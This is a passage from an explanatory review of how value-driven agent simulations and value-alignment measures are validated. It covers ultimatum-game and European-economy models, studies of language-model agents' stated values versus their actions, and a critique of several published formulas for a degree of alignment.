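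In the later rounds, the mixed groups came closest to human behaviour. Value agents can't reproduce any change over time. Norm agents matched human demands in almost every round, but their acceptance rate fell to about 50% after the first round, because each responder took the one demand she had seen as her threshold and about half of the new demands exceeded it. The money-maximisers matched neither the average human demand nor the average acceptance rate, although they reproduced some of the small rises and falls. When about ten of the 32 players were norm agents, most of the averages fell within the human intervals, but acceptance did not recover after round five as it did among people.

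### A fit or a prediction

The value agents' success in the first round comes from fitting the model to human data. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of two numbers, the average difference between the importance of wealth and fairness and how much this difference varies between players. They kept the combination that came closest to the two human averages, but two adjustable numbers can often match two averages. They did not fit the variation in demands, and the agents match it less closely. Still, a single distribution of priorities produced both realistic demands and realistic rejections, which the baseline could not do at any setting.

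Falling within a confidence interval is also a lenient criterion. Smaller experiments would have produced wider intervals, and more models would have passed. A model with unrealistic players can still match the human average, since a group in which half demand 400 and half demand 724 has the same average as people do.

Researchers could test some of the model's claims without refitting it. In the best-fitting version, players on average care more about fairness than about wealth. Nobody measured the real players' values, but Mercuur and colleagues suggest checking such settings against data on how values are distributed. The simulated proposers ignore the risk of rejection, so they would demand just as much if the responder had no right to refuse. If real people demand more in that game, the model wrongly represents their caution about rejection as concern for fairness.

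A model that passes these tests may still not describe how people decide outside the laboratory. Mercuur and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which real-life process the game represents, and that people may decide differently when stakes are high and conditions are unstable. A fisher deciding whether to leave her village faces both high stakes and unstable conditions.

### How strongly values predict behaviour

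Psychologists have tested the link more directly by measuring people's values and asking how often they do things that express them. In three studies, Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that the strength of the link varies from value to value:

| Link with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
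| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Norms may partly hide the effect of values. If everyone expects people to help a sick neighbour, even those who care little about benevolence will help, so helping will reveal little about anyone's values.

Single acts are hard to predict from a person's values. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* found that most correlations between a value and one everyday behaviour were quite weak, and only tradition and independence of thought had correlations above 0.30 with a number of behaviours. When the researchers combined many acts, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.47, averaging 0.37. The average partial correlation, which holds other variables constant, was 0.32. Participants reported both their values and their behaviour, so a wish to appear consistent may have raised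 these figures.

Broader reviews agree that the link between values and behaviour is real but weak. Mercuur and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of the European Social Survey in which values predicted 15 actions in every country, and a review of environmental psychology that found a consistent but weak correlation. Even a correlation of 0.37 between a value and a behaviour means the value accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the behaviour.

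An action may also be linked most closely to a value other than the one a designer would expect. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of Schwartz's 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviours meant to express them than with any other set of behaviours. Personal security and caring each correlated most strongly with the behaviours of a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle. A modeller who assigns each action to a single value tree should expect some of these links to be wrong.

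### Agents more consistent than people

Suppose the importance people place on tradition and the number of traditional acts they perform both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.37. About 62% of people who value tradition more than average would then perform more traditional acts than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. In a simulation where the importance of tradition alone determined these acts, the figure would be 100%.

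Most simulated people are not that predictable. In the fishing village, other values, recent choices and a shortage of jobs can all keep a villager from acting on a value. The modeller can therefore calculate the correlation between values and actions in the finished simulation and compare it with the correlation in humans. If it is 0.8 instead of 0.37, the agents follow their values too closely.

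Adding random noise to each choice would lower the correlation between values and behaviour, but it wouldn't necessarily correct the totals. Suppose 30% of villagers care a lot about benevolence, but 90% help after a storm because their neighbours expect it. A simulation in which only the benevolent villagers help would underestimate helping by 60 percentage points. Noise would make some of the others help and some of the benevolent stay at home, but it wouldn't represent the neighbours' expectation. Adding a norm of helping to the model would represent that expectation and explain why benevolence predicts helping so poorly.

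Some modellers build the weak link between values and behaviour into their agents. In *How Culture Influences Individual Behavior During a Pandemic* (Kreulen, de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), simulated citizens act to satisfy needs, and their values affect only the priority of psychological needs such as autonomy and belonging. Physical needs such as food and sleep have the same priority for everyone. Kreulen and colleagues say their model illustrates how differences in infections between countries might arise, and is not meant to explain or predict them. An illustration needs much less evidence than a forecast, but it gives a government little reason to base a lockdown on the results.

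### Matching a pattern across countries

Researchers often lack records of individual choices and can only check a simulation against totals. *A Matter of Values* (Czupryna and Schaff, 2024) simulates the economies of 26 European countries using survey data from 22,125 people in paid work. Each agent either organises a joint project or joins a neighbour's, and the members share the output in proportion to their effort. Agents that place more weight on self-enhancement are more likely to organise a project, and those that place more weight on openness to change are more willing to switch.

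The survey gives these rules some support. People who placed a higher value on self-enhancement were more likely to be responsible for over ten others at work. The data did not include job changes, so Czupryna and Schaff used having worked abroad for more than six months in the past ten years as a rough substitute.

The researchers tried 3,200 versions of the model and kept the one that best reproduced the correlations between people's values and their pay. They then tested it against figures they had not used for fitting. The correlation between simulated and actual output per country was 0.40. For income inequality it was 0.38, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. This is a fairer test than the first round of the ultimatum game, although a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in output between countries.

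The model also reproduced the direction of each link between a country's average values and its output:

| Higher-order group | Correlation with actual GDP per worker | Correlation with simulated output |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Openness to change | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Conservation | −0.50 | −0.41 |

The four matching signs are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The value scores are centred, so a country that scores high on one group of values has to score lower on others.

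Even inside the model, these correlations may not show a value's effect on output. When Czupryna and Schaff raised the importance of conservation for every agent and changed nothing else, output rose, even though simulated countries whose agents valued conservation more produced less. They suggest that education may explain the discrepancy with the real data, because people who value conservation more tend to have less schooling. Raising only the value leaves the agents' schooling unchanged.

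The negative effect of self-enhancement depends on the assumption that larger teams are more productive. Under the fitted formula, one team with a total effort of 10 produces about seven times as much as two teams with an effort of 5 each, ignoring a bonus for organisers. Agents who start their own projects split the workforce into smaller teams, so output falls. If smaller teams were more productive, agents with the same values could make the country richer.

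Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern across countries. Rising incomes may lead people to care more about openness to change, a possibility that Czupryna and Schaff accept. Education, technology or capital could influence both values and output. It would help to separate these explanations if the researchers gave every agent the same priorities, kept the real data on education and working hours, and recalculated the correlation with actual output. If it were still about 0.40, the differences in values would have contributed nothing to the match. Czupryna and Schaff do not report such a comparison.

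### Language-model agents under test

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask language models about their values, as they would with people, but the answers may not match what the models do as agents. *Agent-ValueBench* tests this with 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, where the agents use software tools. Each task contains an unstated conflict between two values from one of 28 lists, including Schwartz's ten. Another language model scores the agent's actions against a checklist for each value. Psychologists reviewed the tasks and checklists.

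The 14 models had similar priorities. On Schwartz's list, the agents' actions served security most (an average score of 6.93), followed by self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49). They served hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23) least. These differences are moderate, since scores for individual models on other lists ranged from about 2 to above 9.

This average profile fits Schwartz's circle poorly, but one average profile can't test the circle, which describes how priorities vary together across individuals. Security and self-direction are opposites on the circle but came first and second, while benevolence came near the bottom although its neighbour universalism came near the top. Giving agents complete profiles based on the circle would not test it either, because researchers would get back the structure they had put in. In a better test, researchers would tell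 each agent to care about only one value, such as tradition, and check whether its actions also served neighbouring values more and opposite values less.

An agent's priorities also depended on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. Conformity ranked seventh for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simple harness but second in OpenClaw. Updating the harness could therefore change a simulated agent's priorities, even if the model stays the same.

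The researchers also tried to impose a ranking of five moral values on three of the models. With instructions in the prompt, an average of 1.3 values landed in exactly the right position. A random order would average one, although the researchers chose target rankings that differed as much as possible from the models' usual ones. With instructions stored as a "skill", which the harness loads, the average was 3.7, counting only the best harness for each model.

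Agent-ValueBench compares agents with each other, so it can't show whether they behave like people. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that express different Schwartz values. Ten language models and 47 people in the United States completed a values questionnaire and chose actions. Each person chose actions for a sample of just over 100 questions.

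| Comparison of value profiles | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' questionnaire answers and their own choices | 0.32 |
| People's questionnaire answers and their own choices | 0.41 |
| Average choices of models and of people | 0.99 |
| Choices of any two models | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Profiles of any two people | −0.79 to 0.98 |

The gap between stated values and choices is similar for models and people, but the correlation of 0.41 is not comparable with the 0.37 for everyday behaviour. The everyday study compared different people on the same value, whereas Huang and colleagues compared the ten values within a profile. With ten values per profile, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 means little.

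*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found poor agreement between stated values and chosen actions in six language models. The gap varied by value, country and topic. In one example, about health in Nigeria, a model rejected social power as a value but chose an action that expressed it.

The near-perfect match between the average choices of models and people may be partly due to the questions. Two language models wrote all the possible actions. If the actions that express power tended to be bad advice, both people and models would avoid them whatever their values. This would also weaken the link between choices and questionnaire answers.

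The people differed widely, but the ten models made almost identical choices, so a village of agents using any one of these models without further instructions would have far too little disagreement. The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own values. Huang and colleagues tested this with four models by telling them to act as someone who strongly holds a certain value. On average, the models chose the action matching that value in more than 80% of cases, slightly less often than when they were only asked to identify the matching action. Huang and colleagues treat the drop as a failure to act on values, but for simulating people, the larger problem may be that the agents follow an assigned value too faithfully.

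A stricter test would give each agent one participant's questionnaire answers as its profile and compare its choices with hers. Even a perfect profile would not predict every choice, because people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time. The agent would also have to predict her choices better than the same model without a profile, which may already predict many of them because it resembles the average person so closely.

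## Whether a degree of alignment can be computed

Even if a simulated resident made exactly the same choices as a real one, the simulation would not show how well those choices serve her values. Several papers define a degree of alignment to measure this. Their formulas return a result for any numbers a designer enters. The test of meaningfulness applies to these results too, so a conclusion must hold under every admissible change to the numbers behind it.

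### Importance times satisfaction

Osman and d'Inverno judge a community's behaviour by the properties at the bottom of its value taxonomy. They multiply the importance of each property, I(p), by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, sd(p). They then add up the results and divide by the number of properties, n:

A = Σ I(p) · sd(p) / n

In their example, a community on uHelp has rules that spread tasks evenly among volunteers, so p3, the division of tasks, reaches 0.9. Its incentives for volunteering are less effective, so p1, the balance of requests and offers, reaches only 0.5. p1 has an importance of 1 and p3 has an importance of 0.5.

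(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

The taxonomy also contains p2, which this community has switched off. Osman and d'Inverno treat removing such a property from the diagram as an optional step that makes the taxonomy easier to read, but this choice can change the result. If p2 stays in the count, the program divides by three instead of two, and the degree of alignment drops by a third, to about 0.317. The worked example divides by two, although the formal definition of a community's taxonomy keeps every node, which suggests dividing by three.

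Even if the community fully satisfied both properties, it would score only (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Its score of 0.475 is therefore 63% of the highest score it could get. Because the paper gives the range of the measure as −1 to 1, a reader might instead take 0.475 to mean that the community is less than halfway to full alignment.

This ceiling differs between communities. The table uses the priorities that Osman and d'Inverno give for two groups of uHelp users.

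| Community | Importance of p1, p2 and p3 | Highest score, unused properties left out | Highest score, all three counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mothers | 0.8, 0, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Supporting older people | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If both communities fully meet their own standards, the one that supports older people scores higher when the program leaves out unused properties, and the single mothers' community scores higher when the program counts all three properties. Neither result shows which community is fairer.

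The formula can also lower a community's score when the community raises its standards. The community that supports older people scores 0.9 if it fully satisfies p3. If it then adopts a property for fair reward, with an importance of 0.3, and fully satisfies that too, its score falls to 0.6.

### Dividing by total importance

A simple fix is to divide by the total importance of the properties instead of their number. The example then gives 0.95 / 1.5 = 0.63. Unused properties no longer affect the result, and any community that meets all its own standards scores 1. The importance ratings still need a true zero, as in any weighted sum.

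The repair fails if people can oppose a property, as Osman and d'Inverno allow. If one property has an importance of 0.5 and another −1, the best possible behaviour satisfies the first fully and the second not at all. Its score is 0.5 / −0.5 = −1, which means complete misalignment. A designer can prevent this by replacing the property people oppose with its opposite and giving that a positive importance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid the problem in their 2026 paper by excluding agents who want to hinder a value.

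Dividing by total importance also removes information about how much a community cares about fairness. A community that gives p1 and p3 importances of 0.1 and 0.05 gets the same score as one that behaves the same way but gives them 1 and 0.5. Someone might prefer the original formula because serving a value that people care about deeply seems to count for more. But the original formula combines performance and concern in one number, so a low score could mean that the community behaves unfairly or that it cares little about fairness. Reporting the repaired score next to the importance of fairness would keep the two separate.

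The repaired score measures how far a community meets its own standards. To compare two communities' behaviour, a designer has to judge both by the same standards. The designer can do this in Osman and d'Inverno's model, because the values can belong to someone other than the community being assessed. For example, the single mothers might reach 0.9 on p1 and 0.4 on p3, while the community that supports older people reaches 0.1 on p1 and 0.8 on p3.

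| Whose behaviour | By the single mothers' priorities | By the priorities of the community supporting older people |
|---|---|---|
| Single mothers | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Supporting older people | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Each column compares the two communities by one set of priorities. Comparing 0.67 with 0.80 shows only that the community supporting older people comes closer to meeting its own priorities. Judged by the single mothers' priorities, it is the less fair of the two.

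Even within one community, the score requires satisfaction of p1 and satisfaction of p3 to share a unit. The score for p3 depends on a tolerance, which is the amount of unevenness at which the score reaches zero. Here are two imaginary sets of rules for the community in the original example, with p1 twice as important as p3:

| Rules | p1 | p3 | Alignment | p3 with the tolerance doubled | Alignment with the tolerance doubled |
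|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.725 | 0.71 |

The volunteers do the same tasks in both versions, but doubling the tolerance moves B ahead of A. To defend either result, the designer needs evidence that a tenth of a point on p3 is as large an improvement as a tenth of a point on p1. The designer could get this evidence by asking the members trade-off questions, if they can answer them. Without it, the comparison of A and B depends on a tolerance that somebody chose for another purpose.

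### Averaging strengths of preference

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines alignment in terms of changes from one state to the next. For each person and value, a number from −1 to 1 expresses how strongly the person prefers the state after a change to the state before it. The degree of alignment of a norm with a value is the average of these numbers over all the changes that can occur under the norm. A program can also average over several values or several people.

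One advantage of averaging is that it gives the same result whether scores are combined first across values or first across people. Sierra and colleagues note that the order can matter with other methods. Suppose a rule scores 1 for security and −1 for privacy with one resident, and the reverse with another. A designer who wants to protect the less satisfied resident could average each resident's two scores and take the lower average, which is 0. If she instead took the lower score on each value and averaged those, she would get −1. Plain averaging gives 0 in either order.

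*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies nearly the same measure to a self-driving car. If the car always drives slowly, it stays in a safe state, so the average change in safety is 0. If it drives fast whenever conditions are safe, it can move from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and from unsafe to an accident, a change of −0.4. Barez and Torr report an average of about −0.22 over the possible paths and conclude that driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

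Any negative numbers would produce the same ranking, because driving fast never improves safety in the example. However, the paper's sign convention would reverse the ranking. The paper defines a positive number as a preference for the earlier state, but the example treats a positive number as an improvement.

A score of 0 means that nothing changes, so a car that is always safe and a car that is always in danger both score 0. The measure describes whether a norm makes things better or worse from step to step, so a designer who wants to know how safe the car is has to assess that separately.

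The two papers also average differently. Sierra and colleagues average over all the steps pooled together, while Barez and Torr average each path first. If one path ends after a single step of −0.5 and another has nine steps of 0.1 each, the pooled average is 0.04 and the average of the two paths is −0.2. The norm would count as aligned by Sierra and colleagues' formula and misaligned by Barez and Torr's. The difference disappears if all paths have the same length, as Sierra and colleagues recommend when a program samples the paths.

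### A common unit for values and for people

Averaging over values requires a preference of 0.5 for security to be as strong as one of 0.5 for privacy. Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that judging values by their consequences eventually commits a designer to values with a common measure, although it leaves open how to combine them. Using the same range, −1 to 1, for every value doesn't establish a common measure.

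Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, show how to compute degrees of alignment using a two-player game repeated for several rounds. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 6. If both defect, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing.

For equality, Montes and Sierra convert the Gini index of the players' wealth into a preference between −1 and 1. Perfect equality gets 1, and an index of 0.5, the highest possible for two people, gets −1. For personal gain, they rank the four possible payoffs from lowest to highest and give them evenly spaced preferences of −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. These values depend only on the order of the payoffs, so the highest payoff would still get 1 if it were 90 instead of 9.

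They keep the two values separate. The table shows the result a designer would get by averaging them for the first player after one round. In the last column, −1 corresponds to an index of 1, the limit the index approaches in a large population.

| First player, second player | Equality | Gain | Average | Average with −1 at an index of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 1 | ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
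| Defects, defects | 1 | −⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Defects, cooperates | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cooperates, defects | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.50 |

Mutual defection is better aligned with the first player's values than exploiting the other player if the conversion uses the Gini index's limit for two people, but worse aligned if it uses the limit for a large population. Both conversions rank the outcomes identically for equality and preserve the relative sizes of the differences in the index. They differ in how much equality counts for each unit of gain, which neither the index nor the payoffs can determine.

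According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often use a function for how far a norm promotes a value but typically overlook the mathematics behind it. The paper names the work of Sierra and colleagues as an exception. Their model requires a preference to depend on how far each state satisfies the properties relevant to the value, such as equal pay for men and women. But they leave to future work the formulas for calculating the degree of satisfaction and turning it into a preference, and any justification for a common unit would have to come from those formulas.

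Averaging people's preferences requires a common scale. Suppose two residents each give a new rule 0.3 and a third gives it −0.8. The average is −0.07, so the rule counts as misaligned. But if the third resident uses stronger language than her neighbours, and her objection would be −0.4 on their scale, the average is 0.07 and the rule counts as aligned. Asking her more questions about her own preferences wouldn't settle which score to use, because she can only compare those preferences with each other, not with her neighbours'.

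A designer can give everyone the same range, much as an election gives everyone one vote. This may well be the fairest way to treat the residents, but a decision about fairness provides no evidence that the two residents' gains are smaller than the third's loss. Barez and Torr acknowledge that preferences may not add up. They also say that choosing, for example, a utilitarian rather than an egalitarian method can profoundly change the result, and that the measure has not yet been tested empirically.

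### Counting agreement

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) avoid using strengths of preference by counting how often a model agrees with people. People compare pairs of options and say which serves a value better, or that both serve it equally. A scoring function agrees with an answer if it puts the options in the same order. The measure for a single value, called *coherence*, is the share of answers the function agrees with. It is calculated for each person and then averaged, so somebody who answered three questions counts as much as somebody who answered 30.

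Suppose the commuter judges the bus more sustainable than the train, and the train more sustainable than the car. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 for the bus, train and car reproduce all her judgements, so their coherence is 1. Scores of 1, 0.4 and 0 also have a coherence of 1, because only the order counts. Coherence therefore suits a grounding that contains only rankings.

If a person considers two options equal, the function must give them exactly the same score to get credit for the pair. A learned function will rarely do this, so it gets almost no credit for ties, even if its scores differ only in the fourth decimal place.

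*Representativeness* applies the same count to people's overall choices. The model predicts each choice with a weighted sum, and the measure is

1 − the average, over people, of the share of choices that the model gets wrong

The weighted sum makes this measure more demanding. Suppose the commuter prefers the train to both the bus and the car, and the model gives sustainability and comfort equal weight. The bus and the car then each total 0.5.

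| Train's score on both values | Coherence for each value | Train's total | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both rows rank the three trips the same way on each value, yet the model agrees with her completely in one row and not at all in the other. No choice of weights could raise the agreement in the lower row above one half, because either the bus or the car would still have a higher total than the train. The count uses only the order of the totals, but that order depends on the distances between the scores.

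A program can look for distances that fit, and the one by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learns the scores and weights together. They make coherence the first priority so that the program doesn't change what the values mean to predict more choices. In the Swiss train survey, when they kept only a small fixed penalty for departing from the definitions, the match for a single value system rose from 81% to about 90%, but coherence for time efficiency fell from 1 to 0.64. A high representativeness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the coherence. Dividing the travellers into three groups was sounder, because it raised the match to 84.5% without reducing coherence.

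Representativeness is a share of actual comparisons, so it has a natural zero and a clear unit, but it depends on which comparisons people faced. Suppose a model is always right when one route is better in every respect, and right half the time otherwise. If three of a traveller's nine choices include a route that is better in every respect, the model matches 67% of the choices on average. If six do, it matches 83%. To compare how well two towns' value systems are represented, a researcher has to give both towns similar choices.

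Coherence and representativeness also differ from the other formulas in measuring how well a model describes people's judgements and choices. Osman and d'Inverno's average, by contrast, is meant to show how well behaviour serves a value. A model could score well on the first two by predicting every trip a commuter takes, including those on which she ignores sustainability and later regrets it.

### What a number is still good for

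Suppose the designers of uHelp have thousands of possible sets of rules. The members cannot compare every pair, but a program can search for the few sets with the highest scores, which the members can then examine. Scores can also help detect a decline. If a community's score stays near 0.63 for a year and then drops to 0.45 under the same formula, something has changed and somebody should find out what, even if nobody can say what 0.63 means.

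Tzeng and Dignum call for long-term monitoring of this kind, partly because people don't act on their values every time. In their example, someone who normally cycles to work drives in severe weather, then makes up for it by not taking the car to a museum at the weekend. Scoring only the drive to work would record a lapse that might not show in a monthly average. Averaging treats the two trips as cancelling out, which is reasonable if both are measured in litres of fuel but much less so if they affect different values. Tzeng and Dignum also insist that combining different people's values is a normative question as well as an optimisation problem.

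Errors in the formula matter more when a program searches for the highest score than when a designer compares two designs. A designer comparing rules A and B can vary the tolerance and, if the order changes, treat the two as tied. A search through thousands of options tends to select those the formula overrates. With p1 as Osman and d'Inverno print it, for instance, the program would favour rules under which members constantly ask for help and hardly ever offer it. It is therefore essential that the members inspect the top candidates.

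### Measures that need less

A designer can often reach a useful conclusion without combining the values into a single score. One option *dominates* another if it is better on at least one value and no worse on any. The electric tram, with 0.9 for both sustainability and comfort, dominates the train, with 0.6 for both. This holds under any change to the scores that preserves the order of the options on each value. But none of the original three trips, by bus, train and car, dominates another, so a designer can't use dominance to choose among them.

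Montes and Sierra apply the same idea to people. They call an alignment Pareto optimal if no other combination of strategies would improve one player's alignment without lowering another's. If alignment is measured by personal gain in a single round, mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would gain more by cooperating. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal, including the two in which one player takes 9 and the other gets nothing. The test compares each player's alignment only with the same player's alignment under other strategies, so it needs no common unit, but for the same reason it can't be used to judge whether one player's gain harms the other too much.

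If the designer knows something about the weights, she can report a range. Suppose the uHelp community says only that p1 is at least as important as p3. If p1 scores 0.5 and p3 scores 0.9, the repaired score must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. She can use the same method to check how secure a comparison is. With the original tolerance, rules A beat rules B as long as p1 has less than about 69% of the total weight. If p1 is twice as important as p3, it has 67%, so a slight change in the members' priorities could reverse the result. The designer can vary the tolerance in the same way.

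Rank agreement can compare two value systems without comparing their weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count how many pairs of options two value systems order differently, and use that count to keep their groups of travellers distinct. When they divided the Swiss travellers into three groups, the two most similar value systems still ordered about 43% of the pairs differently.

The simplest alternative is to report each value separately. From the figures of 0.5 for give and take and 0.9 for the division of tasks, the uHelp community can see that its incentives need attention and its rota does not, which it could not see from the combined figure of 0.475. Members must still decide what to do when one figure rises and the other falls, but they can discuss that decision openly, whereas choosing weights for an average settles it in advance.

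The table lists what a designer can report with each kind of representation, and a claim that would go too far.

| Representation | Permitted measure | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Value labels without a grounding | None | "The agent's behaviour is 80% aligned with fairness" |
| A ranking of the options for each value | Dominance; coherence with people's judgements | "The train is the best compromise" |
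| Rankings of the options and a ranking of the values | Choice by strict priority | "The bus is much better aligned than the train" |
| Scores with a common unit, but uncertain weights | A range of totals; options that win at every plausible weight | One exact degree of alignment |
| Scores with a common unit, and weights in that unit | Order of the totals and relative size of their differences, for one value system | "Twice as aligned" |
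| Degrees of satisfaction from 0 to 1 with a common unit, and importance with a real zero | Share of a community's own standards that it meets | "Fairer than a community with other standards" |
| Strengths of preference with a separate unit for each person | Separate results for each person; Pareto optimality | "The gains outweigh the losses" |
| Strengths of preference with a unit shared by all values and people | Average change under a norm | "The situation under this norm is good" |
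| A weighted sum fitted to people's choices | Representativeness, reported with coherence | "These choices serve people's values well" |
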